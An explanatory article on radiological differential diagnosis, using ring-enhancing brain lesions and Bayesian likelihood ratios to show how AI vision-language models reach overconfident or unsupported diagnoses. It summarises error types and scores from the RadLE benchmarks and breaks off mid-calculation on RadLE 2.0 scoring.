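# Differential diagnosis as a check on overconfident conclusions in AI radiology

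## What is a differential diagnosis in radiology?

A differential diagnosis, or differential, is a list of the conditions that could explain what a doctor has observed in a patient, usually ordered by likelihood. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, rely on differentials because an image seldom shows a disease directly. It shows a finding, which is a visible feature such as a mass, an opacity in the lung, or a bright rim around a dark center. Many findings have several possible causes, so the radiologist has to infer the cause from the finding.

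AI systems that read medical images can also go wrong at this step. A system may detect a real abnormality and then diagnose a disease from that finding alone, although other diseases also produce it. This error, called single-finding inference, leads to an unsupported conclusion, which is a diagnosis stated more firmly than the evidence allows, even if it turns out to be right. An obvious remedy is to require the system to list alternative diagnoses and look for evidence that separates them, as radiologists require of themselves. How promising that remedy is depends a good deal on the meaning of "differential", because radiologists use the word for at least three things.

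### From image to report

A radiologist begins by searching the scan. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* (van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues, 2016), a review of 22 eye-tracking articles, found that experts quickly form an impression of the whole image and then inspect suspicious areas slowly and in detail. In some older experiments, experts could pick out abnormal images within about a quarter of a second, but this only required them to notice that something was wrong, not to identify it. Those experiments also used single still images, whereas someone reading an MRI scan scrolls through a long stack of them.

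Next the radiologist describes the findings. Under the European Society of Radiology's *Good practice for radiological reporting* (2011), the description should give the size, density or signal of each abnormality, mention features such as a clear margin or calcification, and avoid loose words like "shadowing". It should also include relevant negatives, which are features the radiologist looked for and did not see. The later steps depend on this description. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025), radiology residents typed their findings into a chatbot to obtain possible diagnoses. When a resident left out the bubbly, multinodular look of one kind of tumor, the suggestions became very unspecific.

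The radiologist lists possible causes of the findings, then looks for discriminating findings, which are much more common in one candidate disease than in another. The radiologist records the result in the impression, the part of the report that interprets what the findings probably mean.

### A ring in the brain

A radiologist who finds a ring-enhancing brain lesion still has much work to do before reaching an impression. Before many MRI scans, the patient receives an injection of contrast material. It leaks into brain tissue where the blood-brain barrier has broken down and makes that tissue look bright on the scan. In a ring-enhancing lesion, the edge brightens and the center stays dark. *Comparative Analysis of Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy and Post-contrast Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Bode, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the ring as a response shared by many kinds of damage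 rather than a sign of one disease.

Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, teaches seven main causes of ring-enhancing lesions through the mnemonic MAGIC DR: metastasis, abscess, glioblastoma, infarct, contusion, demyelination and radiation necrosis. It illustrates them with six scans, each with a different cause, and says that nobody could tell which is which from the single images. Other infections, including tuberculosis and tapeworm larvae, also belong on the list. The radiologist therefore needs further observations, and *Ring-Enhancing Lesions* (Peker, Ünal and colleagues, 2024) and Radiopaedia describe many of them.

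| Cause | In plain words | Observations that make it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Abscess | A walled-off pocket of pus | Thin, smooth wall; water moves poorly in the center; two concentric rims on a scan sensitive to iron and blood products |
| Glioblastoma | A fast-growing tumor that starts in the brain | Thick, irregular wall; high blood volume; spread across the bridge between the two halves of the brain |
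| Metastasis | A tumor seeded by a cancer elsewhere in the body | Rounded lesions of similar size where gray matter meets white matter; high blood volume |
| Demyelination | Loss of the insulation around nerve fibers, as in multiple sclerosis | Incomplete ring, open toward the brain's surface; little swelling; other typical lesions nearby |
| Infarct | A stroke some days old | Enhancement from about the third day; a later scan with damage along a layer of the cortex |
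| Contusion or other bleeding | A bruise or clot | Rim already bright before the contrast injection; shrinkage over time |
| Radiation necrosis | Tissue killed by earlier radiotherapy | Treatment of that area six months to years before; edges that resemble Swiss cheese |

The most useful of these observations comes from diffusion-weighted imaging, an MRI technique that measures how freely water moves. Pus is thick and full of cells, so water in an abscess moves poorly and the center looks bright. Distinguishing an abscess from a glioblastoma greatly affects treatment. According to *The value of whole lesion ADC histogram profiling*, surgeons remove as much of a glioblastoma as they can, while an abscess needs only needle drainage and antimicrobial drugs, after which the patient may recover completely.

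Some findings that look informative do not help distinguish one disease from another. Bode and colleagues examined 45 patients with ring-enhancing lesions at one hospital in India and sorted the causes into infections, tumors, demyelination and vascular disease. Swelling surrounded the lesion in all 45 patients, and 43 had dead tissue in the center, so neither finding could separate the groups. Restricted water movement, judged by eye, did not separate them reliably either, though a map of the measured values did. The sample was small, and the investigators pooled all infections, including kinds in which water often moves normally, so the study is a poor guide to how well restricted water movement identifies an abscess in particular. It does show why radiologists have to ask whether each finding would look different if another disease were present.

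### Three meanings of "differential"

Peker and colleagues describe a 71-year-old man with a ring-enhancing mass in the right parietal lobe, toward the back of the brain, caused by an abscess. A radiologist could have written three quite different things about him and called each a differential.

The simplest differential diagnosis is a list of possibilities, such as metastasis, abscess, glioblastoma and the others in the mnemonic for ring-enhancing lesions. The list helps radiologists remember what to consider, but it would be the same for every patient with such a lesion, so it contains no other information about this man.

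A ranked list, such as "abscess, then glioblastoma, then metastasis", also commits the radiologist to an order, which can be scored. Kim and colleagues had their residents submit up to three ranked diagnoses per case and gave three points if the correct one came first, two if it came second and one if it came third. A ranked list does not explain its order, so a reader cannot tell whether abscess came first because of something on the scan or because the radiologist had seen two abscesses that week.

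In a tested list, the radiologist has checked each alternative against the evidence. For this man, the radiologist might rank abscess as most likely because water movement is restricted in the center and the lesion has two concentric rims. Glioblastoma would be unlikely because Peker and colleagues regard the double rim as the most specific sign for distinguishing it from abscess. The dark rim on one of the sequences is complete, which counts against demyelination, where it is mostly incomplete. Metastasis would be harder to dismiss. Its center does not usually restrict water movement, but metastases from lung, breast, colon and testicular cancers sometimes do, so a history of lung cancer would keep it on the list.

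Ruling out a disease here means using evidence against it to lower its probability below the level at which it would change the patient's care. Listing a disease last does not rule it out. The tested list is the relevant check when someone proposes that an AI system produce a differential before committing to a diagnosis. The other two kinds may help in other ways, such as reminding a doctor of a forgotten disease, but a system can write either without looking at the image again.

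### When one sign is nearly enough

A differential diagnosis does not always need to be long. Some signs are so closely tied to one disease that a radiologist can reasonably name it alone, and listing more alternatives would not make the diagnosis safer. In neurocysticercosis, an infection with tapeworm larvae, the scan may show a cyst with a small off-center nodule inside, which is the head of the larva. Bode and colleagues call this "hole-with-dot" sign highly characteristic of the disease.

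Kim and colleagues chose 40 brain scans to be difficult enough to need research, but they still had to discard 9 of 240 responses because the resident could immediately name the correct diagnosis with confidence.

Radiologists do not fully agree on how far to trust such signs. Radiopaedia says that no single feature of ring-enhancing lesions is pathognomonic, meaning sufficient to prove a disease by itself, but advises treating a cyst with marked central restriction as an abscess until proven otherwise. For the open ring of demyelination, Peker and colleagues give a specificity (the share of patients without the disease who also lack the sign) of 98 to 100%. But *Open-Ring Enhancement in Pseudotumoral Multiple Sclerosis* cites a study in which two neuroradiologists judged the same images independently, with specificities of 94% and 84%, so part of the uncertainty is in deciding whether the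 ring is really open. Many demyelinating lesions have no open ring, so its absence does little to rule out demyelination. For a sign like this, it is sensible to check only that it is present and that nothing else on the scan contradicts it.

### What professional standards require

The European Society of Radiology comes closest to requiring radiologists to test each diagnosis they list. Under its guideline, the impression should aim to give a precise diagnosis when possible, and otherwise an appropriately ranked differential. The differential should be "relevant and limited", and the radiologist should explain the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

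The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, recommends that an impression contain a specific diagnosis when possible and a differential "when appropriate", along with any follow-up studies that would clarify or confirm it. It does not require radiologists to rank the alternatives or give evidence on each. The College describes its parameters as educational tools, not fixed rules.

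In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) say radiologists should explain areas of uncertainty or provide a ranked differential, suggest how to refine it, and point out where non-imaging results, such as blood tests, could change the interpretation. The College discourages stock phrases like "clinical correlation advised". It also requires a named human author to verify and approve all AI-derived content, and says nobody should use an AI-generated format "to imply a degree of scrutiny that has not taken place". A neatly laid out differential could give that false impression.

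The European Society of Radiology and the Royal College of Radiologists also want brevity. The European Society notes that many referring doctors do not read the whole report and may see only the impression, which is a reason to put the decisive evidence there and to keep the list short. All three documents are statements of professional consensus. They establish what radiologists regard as good practice, but none reports an experiment in which explaining the alternatives made diagnoses more accurate.

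### The errors a differential should catch

Psychologists and doctors have named several ways a reader settles on a diagnosis too soon. Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before considering the alternatives or the missing information. Anchoring is staying with a first impression despite later evidence against it. Satisfaction of search is becoming less vigilant after finding one abnormality and so missing a second.

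*Bias in Radiology* (Busby, Courtier and Glastonbury, 2018) illustrates anchoring with the case of a 17-month-old girl who had leg pain and had stopped walking. New bone along her shin looked suspicious for cancer. A fragment near the knee could have raised concern about an injury, but the radiologist described it as a probable normal variant and recommended an MRI scan. A biopsy later showed a healing fracture.

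In another of their cases, a 17-year-old boy had a fever, and a CT scan showed pneumonia in his right upper lung. Antibiotics did not help. Doctors at a second hospital reviewed the images, saw that disease had eroded his ribs, and diagnosed tuberculosis. The first reader had missed the rib damage after finding the pneumonia, and had never considered tuberculosis as a cause of the lung finding.

Busby and colleagues recommend countering premature closure by starting with a broad differential and deliberately narrowing it, and countering anchoring by trying to disprove the initial diagnosis. Satisfaction of search calls for a second look over the image after the first abnormality is found, because a differential for the pneumonia does not directly help the radiologist find a missed rib abnormality. It could help indirectly if considering tuberculosis prompted the radiologist to go back and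 check the bones. Weighing alternatives can correct the interpretation of a finding only after a person or AI system has detected it.

The categories of bias are untidy. A text from the American Roentgen Ray Society (ARRS) treats satisfaction of search as part of premature closure, and *Spectrum of Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) notes that a single error usually involves several biases. In *Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2025 article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the radiologist David Larson includes anchoring and satisfaction of search, but not premature closure, among the biases clearly shown to affect radiologists.

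### The AI terms

The AI systems most relevant here are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Given a scan, such a model can write findings, a differential and an impression in the style of a radiologist. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning given before or alongside the answer. *EuroRadQA*, a benchmark for these models, pairs real multi-image cases with expert-written findings and a discussion of the differential, so that researchers can grade the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. A chain of thought may look like a tested differential even if the model did not use the image to produce it.

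Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a model makes 100 diagnoses with 90% confidence in each and about 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident.

A diagnosis can be correct, well supported or well calibrated without being all three. Suppose a model detects a ring in a brain scan and reports glioblastoma with 95% confidence without checking anything else. The patient may have glioblastoma, but the model's conclusion was still unsupported. Another model might report a probable abscess with 70% confidence, citing restricted water movement in the center of the ring, when the patient actually has an unusual metastasis from lung cancer. That diagnosis is wrong, but the model had good evidence for it, and 70% may have been the right level of confidence, because calibration can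 only be judged over many cases.

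## Why does one imaging finding seldom settle a diagnosis?

A finding supports a diagnosis only if it is more common in that disease than in the alternatives. How probable the disease then becomes also depends on how probable it was beforehand. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two. For a finding F and a list of candidate diseases, the probability of disease i is

P(i | F) = P(F | i) × P(i) ÷ [the sum of P(F | j) × P(j) over all candidates j]

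Here P(i) is the prior probability, the chance that the patient has disease i before the radiologist considers the finding. P(F | i) is the likelihood, the share of patients with disease i who show the finding. The formula applies when the patient has exactly one of the diseases on the list.

### From a ring to a diagnosis

Suppose a radiologist knows that a patient has a brain mass but has not yet looked at how it takes up contrast material. The priors and likelihoods in this table are illustrative.

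| Cause | Prior probability | Chance of a ring | Prior × chance | Probability after seeing a ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastasis | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 32% |
| Glioblastoma | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.280 | 44% |
| Abscess | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 14% |
| Demyelination | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 4% |
| Other causes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.035 | 6% |

The products add up to 0.63, so the probability of glioblastoma is 0.28 ÷ 0.63, or 44%. The ring moves glioblastoma to the top of the list, but a system that diagnosed it from the ring alone would be wrong more often than right. The 80% in the table is the chance that a glioblastoma forms a ring, which is easily mistaken for the chance that a ring is a glioblastoma. Abscesses form rings even more often, but they remain fairly unlikely because they were uncommon to begin with.

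The prior probability of each diagnosis varies a lot between hospitals. In *Clinicodemographic and Radiological Features of Infective Ring-Enhancing Brain Lesions*, Sng, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied 291 patients at a large referral hospital in Singapore and found that 14.4% had infections and 85.6% had tumors. In the Indian sample that Bode and colleagues examined, 62.2% had infections. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Singapore study excluded other causes and patients without a firm diagnosis, but the same ring-enhancing lesion should still lead to different probabilities of infection in the two places. An AI system that bases its confidence on the image alone will give identical scans identical confidence, so for scans like these it can be well calibrated in at most one of the two hospitals.

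### Adding a second finding

The radiologist now looks at the diffusion-weighted images and sees that water moves poorly in the center of the ring, which radiologists call restricted diffusion. To see how far this raises the probability of an abscess, it is easier to work with odds, the probability of a disease divided by the probability of everything else. An abscess at 14% has odds of 1 to 6. Bayes' rule then becomes a single multiplication:

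new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

When a finding is present, its likelihood ratio is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding (sensitivity) divided by the share of patients without the disease who have the finding (1 − specificity).

Karaosmanoğlu (2024), summarizing a European guideline on brain abscess, reports a meta-analysis of 28 studies in which MRI had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 91%. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is 0.92 ÷ 0.09, or about 10. If the odds of abscess were 1 to 6 before the scan, a positive result would raise them to about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. Restricted diffusion would make abscess the most likely diagnosis, but more than a third of such patients would have something else.

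Karaosmanoğlu also reports that 88% of positive results were correct, which looks much better than 63%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a figure that high requires roughly 40% of the patients to have abscesses. Someone who applied the 88% to a hospital where abscesses are rare would be overconfident.

The likelihood ratio itself is uncertain. Xu, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Can diffusion-weighted imaging be used to differentiate brain abscess from other ring-enhancing...*, pooled 11 studies and found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 94%. Those figures imply a ratio of about 16, which would raise the probability of an abscess to 73%. But the pooled ratio they report is only 4.13, which would raise it to 41%. Ratios pooled separately need not match the other figures exactly, but this gap is hard to explain, since 16 is far outside the confidence interval of 2.55 to 6.7.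 A reader could therefore use the same abstract to conclude that an abscess is the probable diagnosis or that it is less likely than not.

A single specificity also combines all the alternative diagnoses, which produce restricted diffusion at different rates. Chinthala, Obeng-Gyasi and colleagues (2025), in *Brain metastasis mimicking brain abscess*, reviewed 28 studies and found restricted diffusion in 22% of 551 patients with metastases. They included only studies that mentioned the finding, and they counted partial restriction, so the figure probably overstates how often a metastasis looks just like an abscess. The rate was 19% in the two largest studies combined. *Tumefactive demyelinating lesions*, a study of 26 patients in Thailand, found restricted diffusion in the center of the lesion in only 4% of those who had diffusion imaging.

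The next table uses these estimates, rounded, with illustrative values for glioblastoma and the other causes.

| Cause | Probability after the ring | Chance of central restriction | Probability after both findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abscess | 14% | 0.92 | 56% |
| Metastasis | 32% | 0.20 | 27% |
| Glioblastoma | 44% | 0.05 | 9% |
| Other causes | 6% | 0.30 | 7% |
| Demyelination | 4% | 0.04 | 1% |

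The probability of an abscess is 56%, somewhat lower than in the simpler calculation. Metastasis is the main remaining alternative in the table, so the next observation should help distinguish an abscess from a metastasis, since further evidence against demyelination would hardly change the probability of an abscess.

### Findings that change nothing

If every candidate disease produces a finding equally often, the finding does not change the probability of any of them. When its likelihood is c in each disease, c multiplies the numerator of Bayes' rule and every term in the denominator, so it cancels and leaves the prior probability. The swelling that surrounded every lesion in Bode and colleagues' sample is the simplest case, with c equal to 1. Extensive swelling may need urgent treatment, and it is good evidence that something is wrong because a healthy brain does not show it. But it does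 not help distinguish between diseases that all cause it equally often.

In the Singapore data, having several lesions was nearly useless for distinguishing infections from tumors. More than half of the patients in both groups had them (29 of 42 with infections and 150 of 249 with tumors), so this finding should raise the probability of infection only from 14% to 16%. Fever was much more informative. It was a presenting complaint in 16 patients with infections and 10 with tumors, so 62% of the patients who presented with fever had an infection.

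The absence of fever was weak evidence against infection, because most patients with infections had no fever. Infection was still the cause in 10% of the patients without fever. Fever also does not distinguish infection from other causes in every setting. In Bode and colleagues' sample, half of the patients with infections had a fever, as did 10 of the 17 patients with other causes. The groups were small, but a doctor who applied the likelihood ratio from Singapore at that hospital could have been badly misled.

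Whether a finding helps distinguish two diseases can also depend on how exactly it is described. In the Thai study, 22 of the 24 demyelinating lesions with diffusion imaging had restricted diffusion somewhere, nearly always at the edge. Abscesses show restricted diffusion about as often, so a system that records only "restricted diffusion" can't use it to tell the two diseases apart. On these figures, restricted diffusion in the center is more than 20 times as common in abscess as in demyelination, so the system should also record the location.

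### What a missing disease does to confidence

All of these calculations depend on the list containing the patient's disease. Suppose it may not, and let m be the probability, given everything seen so far, that the true cause is missing from the list. A system that divides 100% among the listed diseases is really calculating the probability of each one on the assumption that the list is complete. Call that stated probability s. The listed disease is the true cause only if two things hold: the true cause is somewhere on the list, which has probability 1 − m, and it is this disease and not another listed one, which has probability s. The correct probability is therefore

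s × (1 − m)

If a system gives abscess a probability of 80%, but the diseases missing from its list have a combined probability of 30%, the correct figure for abscess is 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. The system would be overconfident by 24 percentage points even if it had weighed the listed diseases perfectly. This correction does not apply if the system has already reserved a realistic share for "something else", although people, too, tend to underestimate the probability of what a list leaves out.

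The omission multiplies the probabilities of all the listed diseases by the same factor, so their order does not change. A benchmark that scores only whether the right disease comes first may therefore not reveal the problem. It shows up in a comparison of the system's stated confidence with how often the system is right.

The probability of a diagnosis missing from the system's list can also grow as evidence comes in. *Diffuson-weighted MR Imaging of ring-enhancing intracerebral lesions* included 15 subacute hematomas, which are clots some days or weeks old. Their centers were always very bright on diffusion-weighted images and had low measured water movement (restricted diffusion), as in abscesses, whereas gliomas and metastases had high values. Suppose a patient with a ring-enhancing lesion has a 15% chance of an abscess, a 75% chance of a tumor and a 10% chance of a hematoma, but the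 system's list omits hematoma. If restricted diffusion occurs in 92% of abscesses, 9% of tumors and 90% of hematomas, finding it raises the probability of a hematoma from 10% to 30%. The system would report a 67% chance of an abscess when the correct figure is 47%.

Leaving hematoma off the list makes the percentage wrong, and it also removes a reason to check whether the rim was already bright before the contrast injection.

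### What it takes to rule a disease out

Radiologists often count the absence of an expected sign as evidence against a disease. The likelihood ratio for an absent sign is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. For a sign with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, that is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have a disease. An imaging sign is absent in 40% of those patients, or 120, and in 630 of the 700 patients without the disease. Of the 750 patients who lack the sign, 120 have the disease, or 16%. The absence of the sign has roughly halved the probability of disease from 30%, but few doctors would rule out a serious disease at 16%.

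Higher specificity would not solve this problem. Even if nobody without the disease had the sign, its absence would multiply the odds by 0.4 and leave a probability of about 15%. The absence of a single sign can rule out a disease only if almost every patient with the disease has that sign. The absence of several weaker signs can also rule it out, but lowering the probability from 30% to below 2% would take four absent signs of this strength, each providing independent evidence.

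The open ring of demyelination has much the same weakness. It was present in 13 of the 26 Thai patients, a sensitivity of 50%. *Open-Ring Enhancement in Pseudotumoral Multiple Sclerosis* cites specificities of 94% and 84% for the two readers. With these values, an open ring multiplies the odds of demyelination by about 8 for the first reader and 3 for the second. Its absence multiplies the odds by 0.5 to 0.6 for either reader.

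Restricted diffusion is much more useful for ruling out an abscess. With Karaosmanoğlu's figures, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.08 ÷ 0.91, or 0.09, and lowers the probability of an abscess from 14% to 1.4%. But Karaosmanoğlu notes that MRI may be less sensitive after a patient has taken antibiotics for several weeks. If treatment reduced the sensitivity to 60%, an illustrative figure, the same result would lower the probability only to 7%. The type of infection matters too. In Singapore, all 18 patients with ordinary bacterial abscesses who had an MRI scan showed a bright center or other bright area on diffusion imaging, but only 5 of 9 patients with tuberculous abscesses did. The absence of this sign would therefore not justify a system in ruling out all infection.

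How unlikely a condition must be before a doctor dismisses it depends on what would happen if the doctor were wrong. Five of the 20 Singapore patients with ordinary bacterial abscesses died within 90 days, and Sng and colleagues attribute three of the deaths to the abscess or the infection. A doctor might reasonably keep investigating a possible abscess at a probability low enough to dismiss a harmless condition.

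An imaging finding can change the probability of a diagnosis without settling it. *An Updated Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic Accuracy of Dynamic Contrast...* pooled six studies of diffusion imaging for a type of breast abnormality. If the probability of cancer was 25% before the scan, a positive result raised it to 42% and a negative result lowered it to 8%. It concluded that diffusion imaging could neither confirm nor exclude cancer in these abnormalities.

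### Counting the same evidence twice

With two findings, it is tempting to multiply the odds by both likelihood ratios. This is correct only if, among patients with the same disease, knowing about one finding would not help anyone predict the other. In general, the likelihood of the pair is

P(F₁ and F₂ | i) = P(F₁ | i) × P(F₂ | F₁ and i)

The last term is the probability of the second finding in patients who have disease i and the first finding. When the two findings have a common cause, this probability can be close to 1 for every disease on the list, so the second finding barely helps to distinguish between them.

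Diffusion imaging makes it easy to count one finding twice. *MRI Clues to Intracranial Infection* shows an abscess that is bright on the diffusion-weighted image and dark on the accompanying map of measured water movement. Both images reflect the same restricted diffusion. If a system treated them as two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, it would raise the probability of an abscess from 14% to 95%. Counting the restriction once gives 63%. The map is still worth checking, because tissue can look bright on the first image for other reasons and the map confirms that the restriction is real, but it adds much less than a second factor of 10.

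Chinthala and colleagues describe a patient in whom two apparently separate findings pointed to the wrong disease. A 58-year-old woman who smoked a pack a day had several ring-enhancing lesions, all with restricted diffusion. Her doctors started antibiotics for suspected abscesses. Surgeons then drew off a few milliliters of fluid that looked like pus, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis. Four days after the operation, the pathology report identified metastatic lung cancer. Thick fluid full of cells and debris could explain both the restricted diffusion and the look of the sample, so the sample's appearance was probably weaker confirmation than it seemed. A chest scan had already found a mass in her lung, which was a different kind of evidence and favored metastasis.

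A long explanation from an AI system can therefore seem better supported than it is. To combine several findings properly, the system needs some information about how often they occur together in each disease, and an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning does not provide it.

### When weighing alternatives can help

An AI system may report a finding that isn't there. Suppose, for illustration, that a system correctly reports whether diffusion is restricted 90% of the time, both when it is and when it is not. The system would then report restriction in about 84% of abscesses and 17% of other lesions, so its report would have a likelihood ratio of about 5, half that of restricted diffusion itself. Starting from 14%, the probability of an abscess would rise to 45% instead of 63%. A system that treated the reported finding as certain would overestimate this probability, however carefully it compared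 the diseases.

The list of possible diagnoses must include diseases that could still have a meaningful probability given the evidence, and those so dangerous that even a small probability matters. It doesn't need every disease that can form a ring. An uncommon one, such as a hematoma, may belong on the list because it produces the same findings as the leading diagnosis.

Finally, the system needs an observation that differs between the remaining diseases, and it has to look for that observation in this patient. Sometimes the scan already shows it. If not, listing the alternatives won't supply the missing evidence, and the system should leave the diagnosis open and name the test that could decide it. For a ring-enhancing lesion, that test may be a biopsy, which identified the microbe in 16 of the 17 infected Singapore patients who had one.

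## How do AI systems reach diagnoses that the images do not support?

An AI system can base a wrong diagnosis on a finding that is in the image or on one that is not there. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) describes both errors in GPT-5, a vision-language model from OpenAI.

One of the images came from a patient with Joubert syndrome, an inherited malformation of the brainstem and cerebellum. In an example of single-finding inference, GPT-5 reported an abnormality in the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, and from that alone diagnosed central pontine myelinolysis, in which nerve fibers in the pons lose their insulation. Its written reasoning ended there, with the words "no further explanations needed".

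A differential diagnosis might have prevented the model from mistaking Joubert syndrome for central pontine myelinolysis. Central pontine myelinolysis usually follows a rapid correction of low blood sodium, and the model had no patient history suggesting this. The disease also leaves the shape of the cerebellum unchanged, whereas in Joubert syndrome the middle part of the cerebellum is small or missing. A model that listed other causes and then checked the cerebellum would have had good evidence against its first answer. But a list of only common causes of an abnormal pons, such as stroke, tumor and inflammation, would have left out Joubert syndrome.

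Another image was a urogram, an X-ray taken after the kidneys have passed contrast material into the urine. The patient had a ureterocele, a balloon-like swelling at the lower end of the tube that runs from the kidney to the bladder. Radiologists could see it clearly. GPT-5 missed it, reported multiple cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease, which would have been reasonable if the cysts had existed. A differential for cysts in both kidneys would not include ureterocele, so weighing those alternatives could not have led to the right diagnosis. The model needed to look at the kidneys and bladder again.

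### Which errors a differential could catch

With help from cognitive psychologists, Datta and colleagues sorted the errors in the models' reasoning into three groups. Perceptual errors are mistakes about what is in the image, interpretive errors are mistakes about what the findings mean, and communication errors are contradictions between the findings and the final answer. The table gives their examples from GPT-5 and the likely effect of a differential diagnosis, which they did not test.

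| Error | Example | Could a differential catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual: missed finding | The ureterocele | Only if a disease on the list sends the model back to the right part of the image |
| Perceptual: invented finding | Cysts in normal kidneys | Only if the model checks the finding itself again |
| Perceptual: wrong location | A parasitic cyst inside the heart, placed only vaguely in the center of the chest | Unlikely, because a cyst elsewhere in the chest has a different list of causes |
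| Interpretive: wrong meaning | A raised collarbone, correctly described, then a diagnosis of a dislocated shoulder instead of a dislocation where the collarbone meets the shoulder blade | Yes, because the right answer belongs near the top of the list |
| Interpretive: premature closure | Joubert syndrome | Yes, if the list includes it |
| Communication: findings contradict the answer | Overinflated lungs and a narrow heart, then "normal" | Possibly, but comparing the answer with the findings is enough |

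Datta and colleagues also describe four patterns of bias that can accompany any of these errors. Of the four, a differential should help most with anchoring, but their example is discouraging. In a patient born with an underdeveloped thigh bone, GPT-5 started from the idea that both thigh bones were displaced. Partway through its reasoning, it identified features of the correct diagnosis but did not use them to reject its first idea. It returned to that idea and ended with a different hip disorder.

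Availability bias leads a model to favor diagnoses that are common in its training data. GPT-5, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung when the patient had a rare malformation of the lung's blood vessels. A differential diagnosis would help only if it included less common diseases. In an example of inattentional bias, a patient had a shrunken liver and swollen veins in the esophagus, but the model focused on a misleading dark area in the spleen and overlooked both. A checklist of organs would address this more directly than a list of diseases.

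The last pattern, framing, came from the test itself. One patient had two abnormal connections between bones of the foot. GPT-5 identified both in its reasoning but named only one in its answer, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis.

How much a differential could help overall depends on how common each type of error is. Datta and colleagues describe perceptual errors, especially missed findings, as prevalent but give no counts. They caution that the written reasoning shows tendencies and does not establish why a model went wrong. Another study also suggests that perceptual errors are common. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a chest imaging study led by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital, in which model accuracy rose from 27% to 76% with expert-written image descriptions. Some of that gain may reflect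 interpretation, because an expert who describes an image also decides which features to mention. But so large a rise is hard to explain unless the models were failing to extract much of what the images contained.

AI systems can fail at interpretation even when no image is involved. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes tests on 29 patient vignettes in which language models often got the final diagnosis right but were persistently weak at building and maintaining a differential diagnosis.

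### The first RadLE test

The errors above come from a test whose prompt required "the single most specific final diagnosis" on one line and prohibited explanations and statements of uncertainty. A model had to answer in the same form whether it rated two diseases equally likely or strongly favored one. The test therefore measured whether a diagnosis was right, but not how well the evidence supported it or whether the model's confidence was appropriate.

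The researchers, at Ashoka University's CRASH Lab in India, collected images from radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Two experienced radiologists chose 50 difficult cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each case had one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. They left out cases with a broad differential, for which a ranked list would have been the best answer.

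Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees read the same cases. The researchers ran five AI models three times each in their reasoning modes in August 2025. They gave one point for an exact diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one.

| Reader | Average score |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 29% |
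| o3 (OpenAI) | 23% |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 1% |

The researchers also ran GPT-5 through its programming interface at three levels of reasoning effort. It scored 25% at low and medium effort and 26% at high effort, although the average time per case rose from about 10 seconds to 66. This would make sense if the model's main problem was perceptual, because more reasoning cannot recover a finding the model missed. But the result is weak evidence about differentials, because the researchers did not tell the model to spend the extra time comparing diseases, and a modest improvement could easily go undetected in a sample of 50 cases.

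These scores soon went out of date. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, November 2025) tested Google's new model on the same cases with the same prompt. The model scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. The web score came from a single run and falls within the trainees' confidence interval (39 to 52%), so the 57% average is better evidence that the model had overtaken them.

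Datta and colleagues' main example of the improvement is a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had got wrong. Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, described its swollen wall and the inflamed fat around it, and explicitly excluded five other conditions, including Crohn disease and a ureteric stone. This reads like a tested differential, but GPT-5 had considered alternatives too. It went back and forth between two forms of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, then considered Crohn disease and returned to intussusception. Datta and colleagues call this premature closure, which seems only half right, since the model compared several diseases at length. It had also failed to identify the appendix reliably, and appendicitis is not among the diagnoses they describe it considering. Gemini may have succeeded more because it found the appendix than because it then excluded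 other conditions.

### RadLE 2.0

The second version of the CRASH Lab's test, released in 2026, scores models on how well they express doubt. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab tested 16 models on 200 cases. For each case, the model gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A correct answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer at high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

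A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

With 200 cases and a maximum of 2,000 points, each case is worth up to 10. If a model stakes c points on an answer that has a probability p of being right, the average result is

p × c − (1 − p) × c = c × (2p − 1)

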